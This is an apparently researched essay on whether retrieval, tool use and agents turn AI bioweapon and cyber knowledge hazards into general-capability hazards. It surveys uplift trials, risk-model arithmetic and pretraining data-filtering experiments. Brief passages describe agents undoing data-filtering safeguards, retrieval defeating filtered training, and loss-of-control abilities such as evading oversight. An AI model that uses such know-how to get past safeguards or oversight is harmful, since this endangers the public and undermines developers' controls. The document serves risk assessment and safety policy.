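# Whether tool use, retrieval and agency turn knowledge hazards into general-capability hazards

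## Knowledge hazards, general capability and why the difference matters

A knowledge hazard is a danger limited mainly by who has certain narrow information, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, which few people have and governments work to keep secret. A general-capability hazard grows with a system's overall ability to reason, use tools and carry out plans. The usual example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Restricting access to a document would not remove this danger, because it depends on what the system can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists abilities a system would need for loss of control, including evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and blocking countermeasures.

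The two kinds of hazard call for different defences. Against a knowledge hazard, a government can classify a file, and an AI developer can use data filtering, which removes documents on a dangerous subject from a model's training data. Both measures depend on the withheld information staying out of reach. An AI system that can search the web, read papers and work through long tasks might find the missing information or work it out. The danger would then depend on the system's general ability, even though it began as a question of who had the information. How far this happens, and for which hazards, is in dispute.

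### Bostrom's typology

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), supplied the standard vocabulary for knowledge hazards. It defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three forms matter here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a weapon blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public, which shortens an adversary's search through the many possible ways of doing harm.

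A knowledge hazard is closest to Bostrom's data hazard, with the added condition that lack of the information must be what prevents the harm. If a design is public and still nobody can build from it, something other than secrecy is the obstacle.

Bostrom's account of idea hazards already contains the argument that people now make about AI. He wrote that the idea alone may be enough guidance for a suitably prepared developer, since "the details can be figured out". The amount of detail someone needs therefore depends on their ability. If a capable AI system takes the developer's place, keeping the details secret becomes less useful as the system improves. Something similar holds for attention hazards, because a machine may be good at searching through many options.

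The same paper describes a forerunner of the general-capability hazard, which Bostrom called an artificial intelligence hazard. This is a threat that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication, and much less from the machinery it can operate at the start. Except in special cases, he did not class it with the hazards of information systems, such as a network failing under attack. It could still fit his typology as a development hazard, a risk that arises when progress in a field of knowledge brings new capabilities.

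### What a model stores, what it looks up and what it does

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections, and whatever the model retains of the text is stored in them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they can hold by training small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while one such model was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. On real text, the models memorised until they were full and then began to learn general, reusable patterns. Limited capacity affects rare facts most. A model can't work out the founding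 year of an obscure museum by reasoning, and storing one year out of about 500 possibilities takes roughly 9 bits in any model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models from many developers on up to 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy on obscure questions rose with the number of parameters, and newer models of a given size did no better than older ones, whereas reasoning skill does fit into ever smaller models. The paper is a single-author company preprint, and its estimates of model size can be off by a factor of three. But the broad pattern agrees with earlier studies that Li cites, and it means that a model can become more skilled without knowing more rare facts.

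Retrieval makes up for some of what a model's parameters lack by finding outside information and placing it in the model's context, the text it can read while it works. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) described an early version that combined the memory in the parameters with an outside store of documents, which engineers could replace to update the model without retraining it. Researchers measure recall and lookup separately. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,000 short factual questions with no search tool. The best model of September 2025 scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted. The researchers chose hard questions and dropped those that every leading model got right, so the score is weak evidence of how well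 models recall ordinary facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has one test for internal knowledge and another for answers found with a search tool. Li also cites work in which retrieval succeeded on obscure facts where stored memory failed. Retrieval can only return documents that someone has made available to the model.

An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven earlier definitions and settled on four properties that come in degrees: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the surroundings), goal complexity and generality. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools made for agents, autonomy depends on how someone configures the system. The ability to pursue complex goals depends largely on the underlying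 model, along with its memory and the length of text it can handle at once. The range of possible actions depends on the tools, so a developer can expand what a system does by connecting one more tool, without further training.

### The picture in 2023

The argument over knowledge and ability has gone furthest in biology, where two documents from the summer of 2023 framed the debate. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) divides the relevant systems into two classes. Language models make existing knowledge accessible to more people, so on their own they would spread capabilities that some people already have. Biological design tools, a kind of biological AI model (a model trained on sequences or structures), extend what experts can do, so on their own they would increase the maximum capability of a few skilled groups. Together, the two could let more people reach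 that higher maximum.

Sandbrink's case for the first half was largely about understanding. A search engine relies on the reader to know what to ask, whereas a language model can combine many sources, fit the explanation to a beginner and raise points the beginner did not know to ask about. He cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and relevant written protocols but still failed in the laboratory. Sandbrink suggested that a good AI assistant might have helped him. The case can equally support the opposite reading, because the scientist already had the documents and must have lacked something else. Sandbrink left open how much of the barrier is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

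He also described the risks as largely speculative. The evidence at the time included a one-hour classroom exercise with chatbots, which had no comparison group using only the internet. Without such a group, researchers can't measure uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed with an AI system than with the next best help.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a stronger claim to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) stated that certain steps in the harmful use of biology involve knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" and require specialised expertise. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI systems could supply this knowledge. The systems of the day could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating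 two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the steps unless developers added safeguards.

That forecast rested on general progress. Amodei roughly measured an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. Together, his growth rates for the three imply an increase of between six- and twentyfold a year. He gave no separate argument that AI would become able to supply the missing biological steps as quickly as it improved at everything else, and he described the underlying study only in very general terms, so outsiders could not check it. The period he named ended in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This finding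 is serious, but it falls well short of showing that the models could supply every missing step.

Sandbrink and Amodei described different tasks. The first is making published knowledge easier to use, which requires search and explanation, so retrieval should help with it directly. The second is supplying a step that no search engine returns, which requires either stored traces of obscure sources or the ability to reason the step out. Early sceptics mostly had the first task in mind. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts their doubt that a language model could give bad actors anything that a search engine did not already offer. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, replied in the article that getting a synthesised answer to a typed question is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. His point counts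 against the sceptics on the first task but does not address the second.

### Why the division is said to blur

Sandbrink expected his two classes to converge. Language models might let people operate biological tools in plain language, help them turn a design into something physical, or eventually outperform the specialised tools at design.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents are now bringing this about by three routes: using biological AI models, modifying them and building new ones. The first route has the most evidence. They cite work in which agents built software pipelines around biological models and designed functional nanobodies (small antibody fragments). The same agent makes a tool usable by novices and lets experts try far more designs, so it falls on both sides of Sandbrink's division. Their own small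 case study of modification, which had no control group, suggests that a coding agent lowers the skill needed to undo a data-filtering safeguard.

Ease of use matters because these tools have been difficult for outsiders. A reporter for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and understood little of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the same outlet that he expects people to ask agents such questions, which the agents will answer by running a set of narrow tools and explaining the output in plain language. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review covering language models, biological models, agents and automated laboratories, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries,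 with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

The third route, building new biological models, is mostly a forecast. Its best support is that some of these models took little labour to build. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, in four months. But labour may not be the limit. Righetti and colleagues are unsure but think data may be a strong bottleneck. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices, while the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures it learned from, cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. An agent that writes excellent code would still need such data. If data is the bottleneck, agents will have changed who can use biological models much more than what those models can learn, and part of the danger will still depend on a narrow body of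 information.

### What turns on the difference

Regulators and companies need an early sign that a model deserves closer scrutiny. The number of operations used to train it is an obvious candidate because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, and some legal duties already start at such a threshold. If a danger follows general ability, a compute threshold can catch it, since heavily trained models tend to be more able. Even then the threshold is a rough guide. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation at the time of use, and a threshold set on the main run misses both. If a danger depends on narrow knowledge, the threshold may fail altogether. Righetti and colleagues quote a 2024 warning by Halstead that models trained with little compute and data may still give significant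 uplift at specific narrow tasks, and they estimate that training AlphaFold 2 on 2026 hardware would cost perhaps $50,000. A compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary software would not flag a model of that size, whatever data it was trained on.

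## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

A model that can search, plan and use tools turns a knowledge hazard into a general-capability hazard only if several separate things are true. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. An AI system or its user can obtain the needed information, by searching for it or by working it out from public sources.
2. General skill is enough to find and combine that information, without special training in the dangerous subject.
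3. General troubleshooting can replace experience, so a beginner with a good adviser can do what would otherwise take years of practice.
4. Planning and tool use carry over from harmless work to harmful work.
5. The user can buy or automate whatever is left, such as materials, equipment and manual labour.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists ways agents may reduce the expertise a user needs, including by choosing tools, troubleshooting and running whole workflows. Most of the list describes what agents may do in the future, and each item needs its own test.

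Anyone judging the argument has to test its premises against a particular hazard and kind of actor, because a premise can hold for attacks on software and fail for a weapon that needs controlled material. If one premise is false for a hazard, the full argument fails there, though AI may still help with part of the work. Negative results also go out of date. If a model from 2025 can't do something a premise requires, that premise is false for that model, but a lasting refutation needs a reason why a better model would fail too.

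### Evidence that would refute each premise

The premise about obtaining information fails wherever the decisive facts are secret and nobody can derive them from public sources. A fair test would give a capable agent unrestricted search and plenty of time, and people who legitimately hold the information would then judge how close it came. Repeated failure by increasingly capable agents would count against the premise, unless the test was closed-book and so left out search. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test along these lines by the UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio, which measures whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI models from limited information. Some developers withhold details of their models to limit misuse, but this offers little protection if an agent can fill the gaps.

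Researchers could test whether general skill is enough by giving the same documents to several models. It would weaken the premise if only models with special training in the subject succeeded, or if models with better general reasoning did no better than weaker ones. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of computer-based biology tasks for agents. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that leading models matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical procedures, but had more mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity. The premise therefore looks stronger where someone has already written the method down, though the comparison can't separate general skill from the biology that the models learned in training. Evidence from security separates general skill from specialist training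 more clearly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train that model on security tasks, and that its security skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so this evidence rests largely on the company's word.

If beginners who received correct advice and followed it as well as they could still failed as often as beginners without it, that would suggest that advice can't replace experience. Written tests can't show this. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that several models outperformed most human virologists on questions about troubleshooting practical work, but a beginner must also notice what went wrong and describe it accurately. Experts disagree about how much this matters. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons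 Policy* argues that assessments of the danger give too much weight to explicit knowledge, and too little to tacit knowledge and the work of joining the stages together. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that reliance on tacit knowledge has made safety assessments falsely reassuring. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If so, AI has less experience to replace than the term "tacit knowledge" suggests.

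The premise that ability carries over from harmless tasks to dangerous ones matters because researchers mostly test models on proxy tasks, harmless tasks chosen because they need the same skills. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents could manage initial interactions with specialist biological tools. That leaves open whether the same agents could complete a harmful design project, and the researchers call for targeted tests of design ability. A direct test would pair each proxy with a closely matched restricted task under secure conditions. The model's refusals would be switched off, because a refusal comes from a safeguard and doesn't show whether the model has the underlying ability. If the proxy scores did not predict the scores on the restricted tasks, the premise would fail.

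The last premise, about what money and machines can provide, fails for an actor who needs something that no one will sell them and no machine can replace. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* holds that physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening. A laboratory built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University illustrates both points. AI agents there turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the instruments. But as Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, people still built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. The laboratory's demonstrations involved no cells or animals. Someone with access to such a laboratory would need less skill, but getting access is itself a material bottleneck. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a paper on common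 danger thresholds for AI companies, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) regard the protection from physical barriers as "a monitored, time-limited assumption".

### Three conclusions that need separate support

People often treat three conclusions drawn from these premises as one. The first is that stored knowledge is no longer necessary, because a model can look up what its parameters lack. The second is that the danger rises with general ability. The third, which matters most to regulators, is that a threshold on general ability would detect the danger in time.

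A hazard could stop depending on a model's stored knowledge without growing as models become more capable. Suppose the relevant manual is public, any search tool finds it, and a modest model explains it as well as an excellent one. The manual then doesn't need to be in the model's parameters, but a better model adds nothing because the information stage is already as easy as it can get. The danger would depend on something else, such as who can get the materials. Biology shows a partial version of this pattern. Anterola and colleagues report that models have reached the ceiling on long written questions about planning, while measured help across the whole path to harm remains low and has not risen steadily from one model to the next. So retrieval can make data filtering pointless for a given hazard without turning that hazard into a general-capability hazard.

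Suppose instead that the danger does rise with general ability. A threshold can still be set in the wrong place. If a hazard becomes serious at 60 on some index of ability and the rule applies only from 70, every model between the two goes unexamined. The threshold may also rest on a poor proxy for ability, such as training compute, or on an average that hides uneven skills. The rule can also miss a small specialised model altogether, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a relatively lightweight one can design new viruses that infect bacteria.

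A threshold can also be too low to be informative. Anterola and colleagues report that leading models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, while human experts score about 22%. Because models have already passed expert level, the researchers treat that level as a precondition for concern rather than a trigger. They would instead check whether models help with the stages that still hold people back.

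Even a well-placed threshold works only if developers act on it. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. The danger was visible in general terms in both cases, but only OpenAI had a formal threshold for cyber capability, and it introduced safeguards under that threshold. Anthropic's stronger result activated no formal protocol, although the company did restrict the model's release.

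### The product model

How much a rise in ability matters depends on what else an attacker must get right, and a simple model makes this precise. Suppose that causing harm requires an actor to complete several stages in order. Anterola and colleagues write the chance of completing all of them as a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing one stage, given that the actor has completed every earlier one. To get from success to danger, they multiply by two more quantities:

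Expected harm per year = number of attempts × P(success) × harm per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar calculation. It starts with a baseline for actors who use little or no AI, then estimates how AI changes each factor.

The following example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic and describes no real hazard. Three of its five stages depend mainly on information, and AI raises the chance of completing each from 0.5 to 0.9. The other two depend on physical work, and AI does not change their success rates. In case A, both physical stages have a success rate of 0.5. In case B, one of them has a success rate of only 0.02.

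| Invented case | Three information stages | Two physical stages | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without AI | 0.5 each | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.031 |
| A, with AI | 0.9 each | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.182 |
| B, without AI | 0.5 each | 0.5 and 0.02 | 0.001 |
| B, with AI | 0.9 each | 0.5 and 0.02 | 0.007 |

AI makes success about 5.8 times as likely in both cases. The physical stages are equally likely to succeed with or without AI, so they cancel out of the ratio, which leaves (0.9 ÷ 0.5)³, or 5.83. But the absolute chance of success with AI is 25 times as high in case A as in case B.

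The physical stages also cap overall success. Even if AI made all three information stages certain, overall success would reach 0.25 in case A and only 0.01 in case B. Raising the weak physical stage in case B from 0.02 to 0.5 would multiply overall success by 25, far more than the whole improvement in the information stages. Evaluators who spend most of their effort on knowledge tests may therefore be measuring the stages that now matter least.

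### Why relative uplift and absolute danger need separate figures

A study that covers only the information stages could correctly report an uplift of 5.8 in either case, so its readers couldn't tell which case applied. An absolute figure alone doesn't show how much of the danger comes from AI. A low chance of success per attempt also doesn't always mean a low danger, because the danger depends on the number of attempts. With 200 attempts a year, the 0.007 of case B would produce about 1.5 successes a year. With one attempt every ten years, the 0.182 of case A would produce one success in roughly 55 years.

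The chance of a disaster can rise several-fold and still be low in absolute terms. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic caused deliberately by one person or a very small group. He assumed that AI raised the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who could make a complex virus by 10 percentage points, and that it also helped to produce workable attack plans. The estimated chance rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, nearly sevenfold, but about 99 years in 100 would still pass without such an epidemic. Because the harm would be so large, the expected toll rose from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year.

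These figures are uncertain, and Righetti's 90% ranges overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI. Their broad agreement with Righetti is some evidence that he is not an outlier, but they were judging the same model and had no record of such attacks to check it against.

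Relative uplift can be hard to measure even in a controlled trial. Active Site, a research non-profit, compared novices working in a laboratory with and without AI, but so few finished all the core tasks that its estimate of uplift ranged from 0.69 to 2.4 times. The organisation explains that when overall success requires completing several difficult tasks, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Measuring single tasks gives steadier estimates but weaker evidence about whether novices can complete the whole process.

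### Testing the model's assumptions

The worked example leaves out several features of real attempts, and most of them make the simple product too low.

Multiplying the success rates of the stages is always valid if each rate is measured among actors who have completed the earlier stages. It goes wrong when researchers measure each rate across all actors and multiply the averages as if the stages were independent. In another invented case, half of all actors are skilled and succeed at each of five stages with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed at each with probability 0.1. The average at every stage is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.031. The true probability of completing all five stages is 0.295, more than nine times as high, because the actors who pass one stage are mostly skilled and so are likely to pass the next. Anterola and colleagues deal with this in their biological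 model by estimating the rates separately for each type of actor.

AI help at one stage of an attack can also affect the next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of preparation. If a risk model already sets the success rate of preparation at 100%, AI can't raise it, so the benefit of better preparation has to appear in later stages. A pass-or-fail model also omits partial results, such as an intrusion that fails but leaves the victim with higher recovery costs.

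Good estimates depend on assigning failures to the right stage. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to one task in Active Site's trial. The original records appeared to show that 56 of the 77 people in the AI group had chosen the right components, and 12 of them went on to succeed. That is a rate of 21% for the hands-on work, which made lack of experience look like the main obstacle. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right components and the right method, so the hands-on rate could be as high as 41%. Overall success was 12 out of 77 on either reading. But much of the apparent failure of hands had been a failure of choice, which better advice might prevent. (Some of those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, which is why 41% is an upper figure.)

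Repeated attempts can weaken a bottleneck. If an actor makes ten independent attempts at the stage with a 0.02 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. In case B this raises overall success with AI from 0.007 to about 0.067. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a person who misunderstands a step will probably repeat the mistake, and each attempt may use up materials or attract attention. AI could therefore help by finding the cause of a failure so that the next attempt is different, and a test of first attempts would miss this effect. In cyberattacks, AI could also increase the number of attempts directly. Anterola and colleagues note that with fully autonomous systems, the volume of attacks may come to depend on AI capability rather than on the number of attackers.

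Alternative routes have a similar effect. An actor who can complete a stage in any of three independent ways, each with a 0.02 chance of success, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98³, or about 0.059. Counting only one route would understate that probability almost threefold. Anterola and colleagues think this applies to obtaining materials and to delivery in biological attacks, though they call the number of real substitutes a contested judgement. Routes that share an obstacle, such as a need for the same scarce equipment, add much less than the formula implies.

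The example also follows one fixed type of actor, whereas AI may change who is able to try. Righetti estimates that the number of people able to make a virus without being stopped rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but that the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups he considers less likely to try than biologists with doctorates and laboratory training. AI may also mainly help a few well-equipped groups. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that current agents are good at organising structured work but still poor at handling ambiguous laboratory results, so they most help actors who already have automated facilities. For these groups, the bigger change may be in harm per success, which the worked example holds fixed.

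There is more data for correcting these assumptions for some hazards than for others. Researchers can check their stage rates for cyberattacks against breach reports and simulated networks. But Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero. Estimates for the biological stages therefore come from structured expert judgement, and asking more experts can narrow the range of estimates without showing that it is right.

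## Testing whether retrieval replaces stored knowledge

Part of the argument depends on whether a model must have stored a piece of knowledge to use it. Researchers can test this directly on models instead of relying on expert estimates. The cleanest method is to train a model on data that lacks the knowledge, confirm that the model doesn't have it, and then supply a text that contains it. If the model can answer questions on the subject with the text, the text has replaced stored knowledge. If it still can't, the documents left out of training must have contained something more that it needed, such as the background to follow the text.

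This test is expensive because it requires training whole models from scratch, and the companies that can easily afford it publish little. Fortune (2025) quotes Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, as saying that the large AI companies "could absolutely do this" but are very secretive about how they train. OpenAI had reported filtering hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. But in August 2025, *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's plain-language account of its own experiment, pointed out that no developer that reported filtering had described how much it removed or measured the effect.

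### Training a model without the knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on that experiment, filled much of this gap. The researchers trained several language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per model. Of these, 500 billion came from web pages and 50 billion from a final training stage richer in scientific papers and instructions. The models had the same design and differed only in which documents the researchers had removed, so a difference in scores can be traced to the missing documents.

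The filter works in two stages. First, a program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms taken from papers on dual-use biology, which is research with both beneficial and harmful applications. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data, and about 92% of the web documents passed at this stage. A classifier, a small model trained to sort texts into categories, then decides which of the rest to remove. In one check, the word list caught 98% of the target documents. But when the check included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it caught were real targets. The classifier is meant to keep the harmless ones in the training data.

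O'Brien and colleagues focused on two filters. The strong filter removed every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the final-stage documents. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Filtering added less than 1% to training computation, even with the classifier running on all the data.

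### What the filtered models no longer knew

The researchers measured the missing knowledge with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2024. Subject experts developed the 1,273 four-option questions to cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which uses WMDP to test a different safeguard, notes that the benchmark's creators removed operationally sensitive information before release. A low score therefore shows that a model lacks this nearby knowledge, but is only indirect evidence about whether it lacks the dangerous knowledge itself.

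The questions are also easier to guess than they look. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random choice. Three larger language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. They also used a completion format, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options side by side.

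| Model | Robust multiple choice (chance 25%) | Completion format (chance 25%) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models were near chance only in the completion format. On the robust multiple-choice questions, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of this may be skill at multiple-choice tests and some may be knowledge that got past the filter, but the two can't be distinguished from the scores. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the filtered model scored lower because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. When they gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra practice in the format, both improved by about two points and the gap remained.

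Filtering barely reduced general ability. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a single test of text comprehension, so it is safer to conclude that this filter did no harm than that it improved general ability.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic obtained a smaller effect with a different filter, which removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the model's lead over guessing, with no significant loss on harmless tests. They also found that a filter's success is hard to predict. One classifier did best at sorting synthetic documents, but when they added it as a second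 stage, accuracy on the WMDP questions rose slightly. They suggest this happened because real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

### Giving the models something to read

For the decisive test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on dual-use biology. They asked for questions with a single correct answer that experts would already know, but that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models then took the 1,000-question test both closed-book, with no source text, and open-book, with the abstract supplied.

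The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but did far better on the open-book test, where they came near the unfiltered model. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap may be because the best answers draw on stored knowledge as well as the text. The two tests differed only in whether the model was given the abstract, so this is good evidence that a model can use a fact it never stored. A different kind of safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, stopped models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

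The open-book test measured little beyond reading comprehension. EleutherAI compares it to perfect retrieval, because the models always received the right passage and nothing misleading. A real search returns outdated papers, contradictory results and pages that match the search terms but cover a different subject. The models did not have to choose a query, decide which source to believe or notice that an important detail was missing. Each question also came from a single abstract, so the test did not measure whether the models could combine facts from several papers.

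The models had 6.9 billion parameters and no training as assistants or agents, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even other open models of similar size outperform them. Their weakness makes the reading result more convincing, since a stronger model should find it easier to pick an answer out of a paragraph. But the result does not help predict how well a large agent would search, because reading one given abstract does not test how a system chooses among thousands.

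The filters were also designed to leave ordinary biology in place, so the models probably kept much of the vocabulary they needed to follow an abstract. A broader filter might remove enough background knowledge that the models could no longer understand one, but it would also make them less useful to everyone who uses them for legitimate biology. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

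### Whether a person could use the same search tool

O'Brien and colleagues respond to their own result in a footnote, arguing that if a model can find the dangerous text with a search tool, a person could use that tool directly, so the model is likely to add little. If they are right, the danger never depended on knowledge stored in the model, and retrieval defeats the filter without creating much uplift.

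In their experiment, the reply is true almost by construction. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial given the abstract, so a person with the right abstract would not need a model.

The reply that people can use the same search tool themselves is weaker when the information is scattered. If a task depended on ten facts, each in one of a different set of 20 plausible papers, a person who had to read all 200 papers at half an hour each would need 100 hours. Many people would give up long before that, whereas an AI agent could read them in a small fraction of the time.

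Speed is useful only if the agent also judges sources well. Suppose it identifies the correct version of each fact with probability 0.9, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten facts are right is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At 0.98 per fact, it rises to about 0.82. The less accurate agent would save its user 100 hours of reading but make at least one error about two times in three, and a novice might be unable to tell which fact was wrong. How much a model adds therefore depends on how scattered the sources are and how reliably it chooses between them, and the open-book test removed both difficulties.

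The user's knowledge matters too. Transformer describes models as able to troubleshoot specific problems "for people who know what to ask for". An agent can reduce this requirement by breaking a broad request into narrower searches, but the user must still recognise whether the result answers the original need. So the footnote is roughly right about facts found on one well-indexed page, but it probably understates the effect of an agent that can assemble an answer from many pages.

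### Chatbots against search in 2023 and 2024

Several early studies examined the same question from the human side, looking at what a chatbot adds for someone who already has the internet. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) describes the one-hour classroom exercise that was part of the evidence when Sandbrink wrote. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with no scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Within the hour, the chatbots named four candidate pathogens and outlined how someone might produce them. The exercise showed that a beginner could get such answers quickly, but it had no internet-only group for comparison.

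In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, added the missing comparison. Twelve small teams played attackers and planned a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios, with seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models from 2023. Experts graded the plans for viability and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model. With only 12 teams, though, the study could have missed a fairly large benefit, because members' skill would vary a great deal from team to team.

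OpenAI reported a larger trial in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, used only the internet, and the other half used the internet and GPT-4. The experts in the GPT-4 group received a research version of the model that would answer risky questions directly. Graders marked the participants' written answers out of 10.

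Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points among the experts and 0.41 among the students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. As with RAND's exercise, this is weak evidence that the true effect was zero. With 25 people in each group, a standard comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large. All four differences favoured access to GPT-4, and the experts gained more than the students, which doesn't fit the idea that chatbots mainly help beginners.

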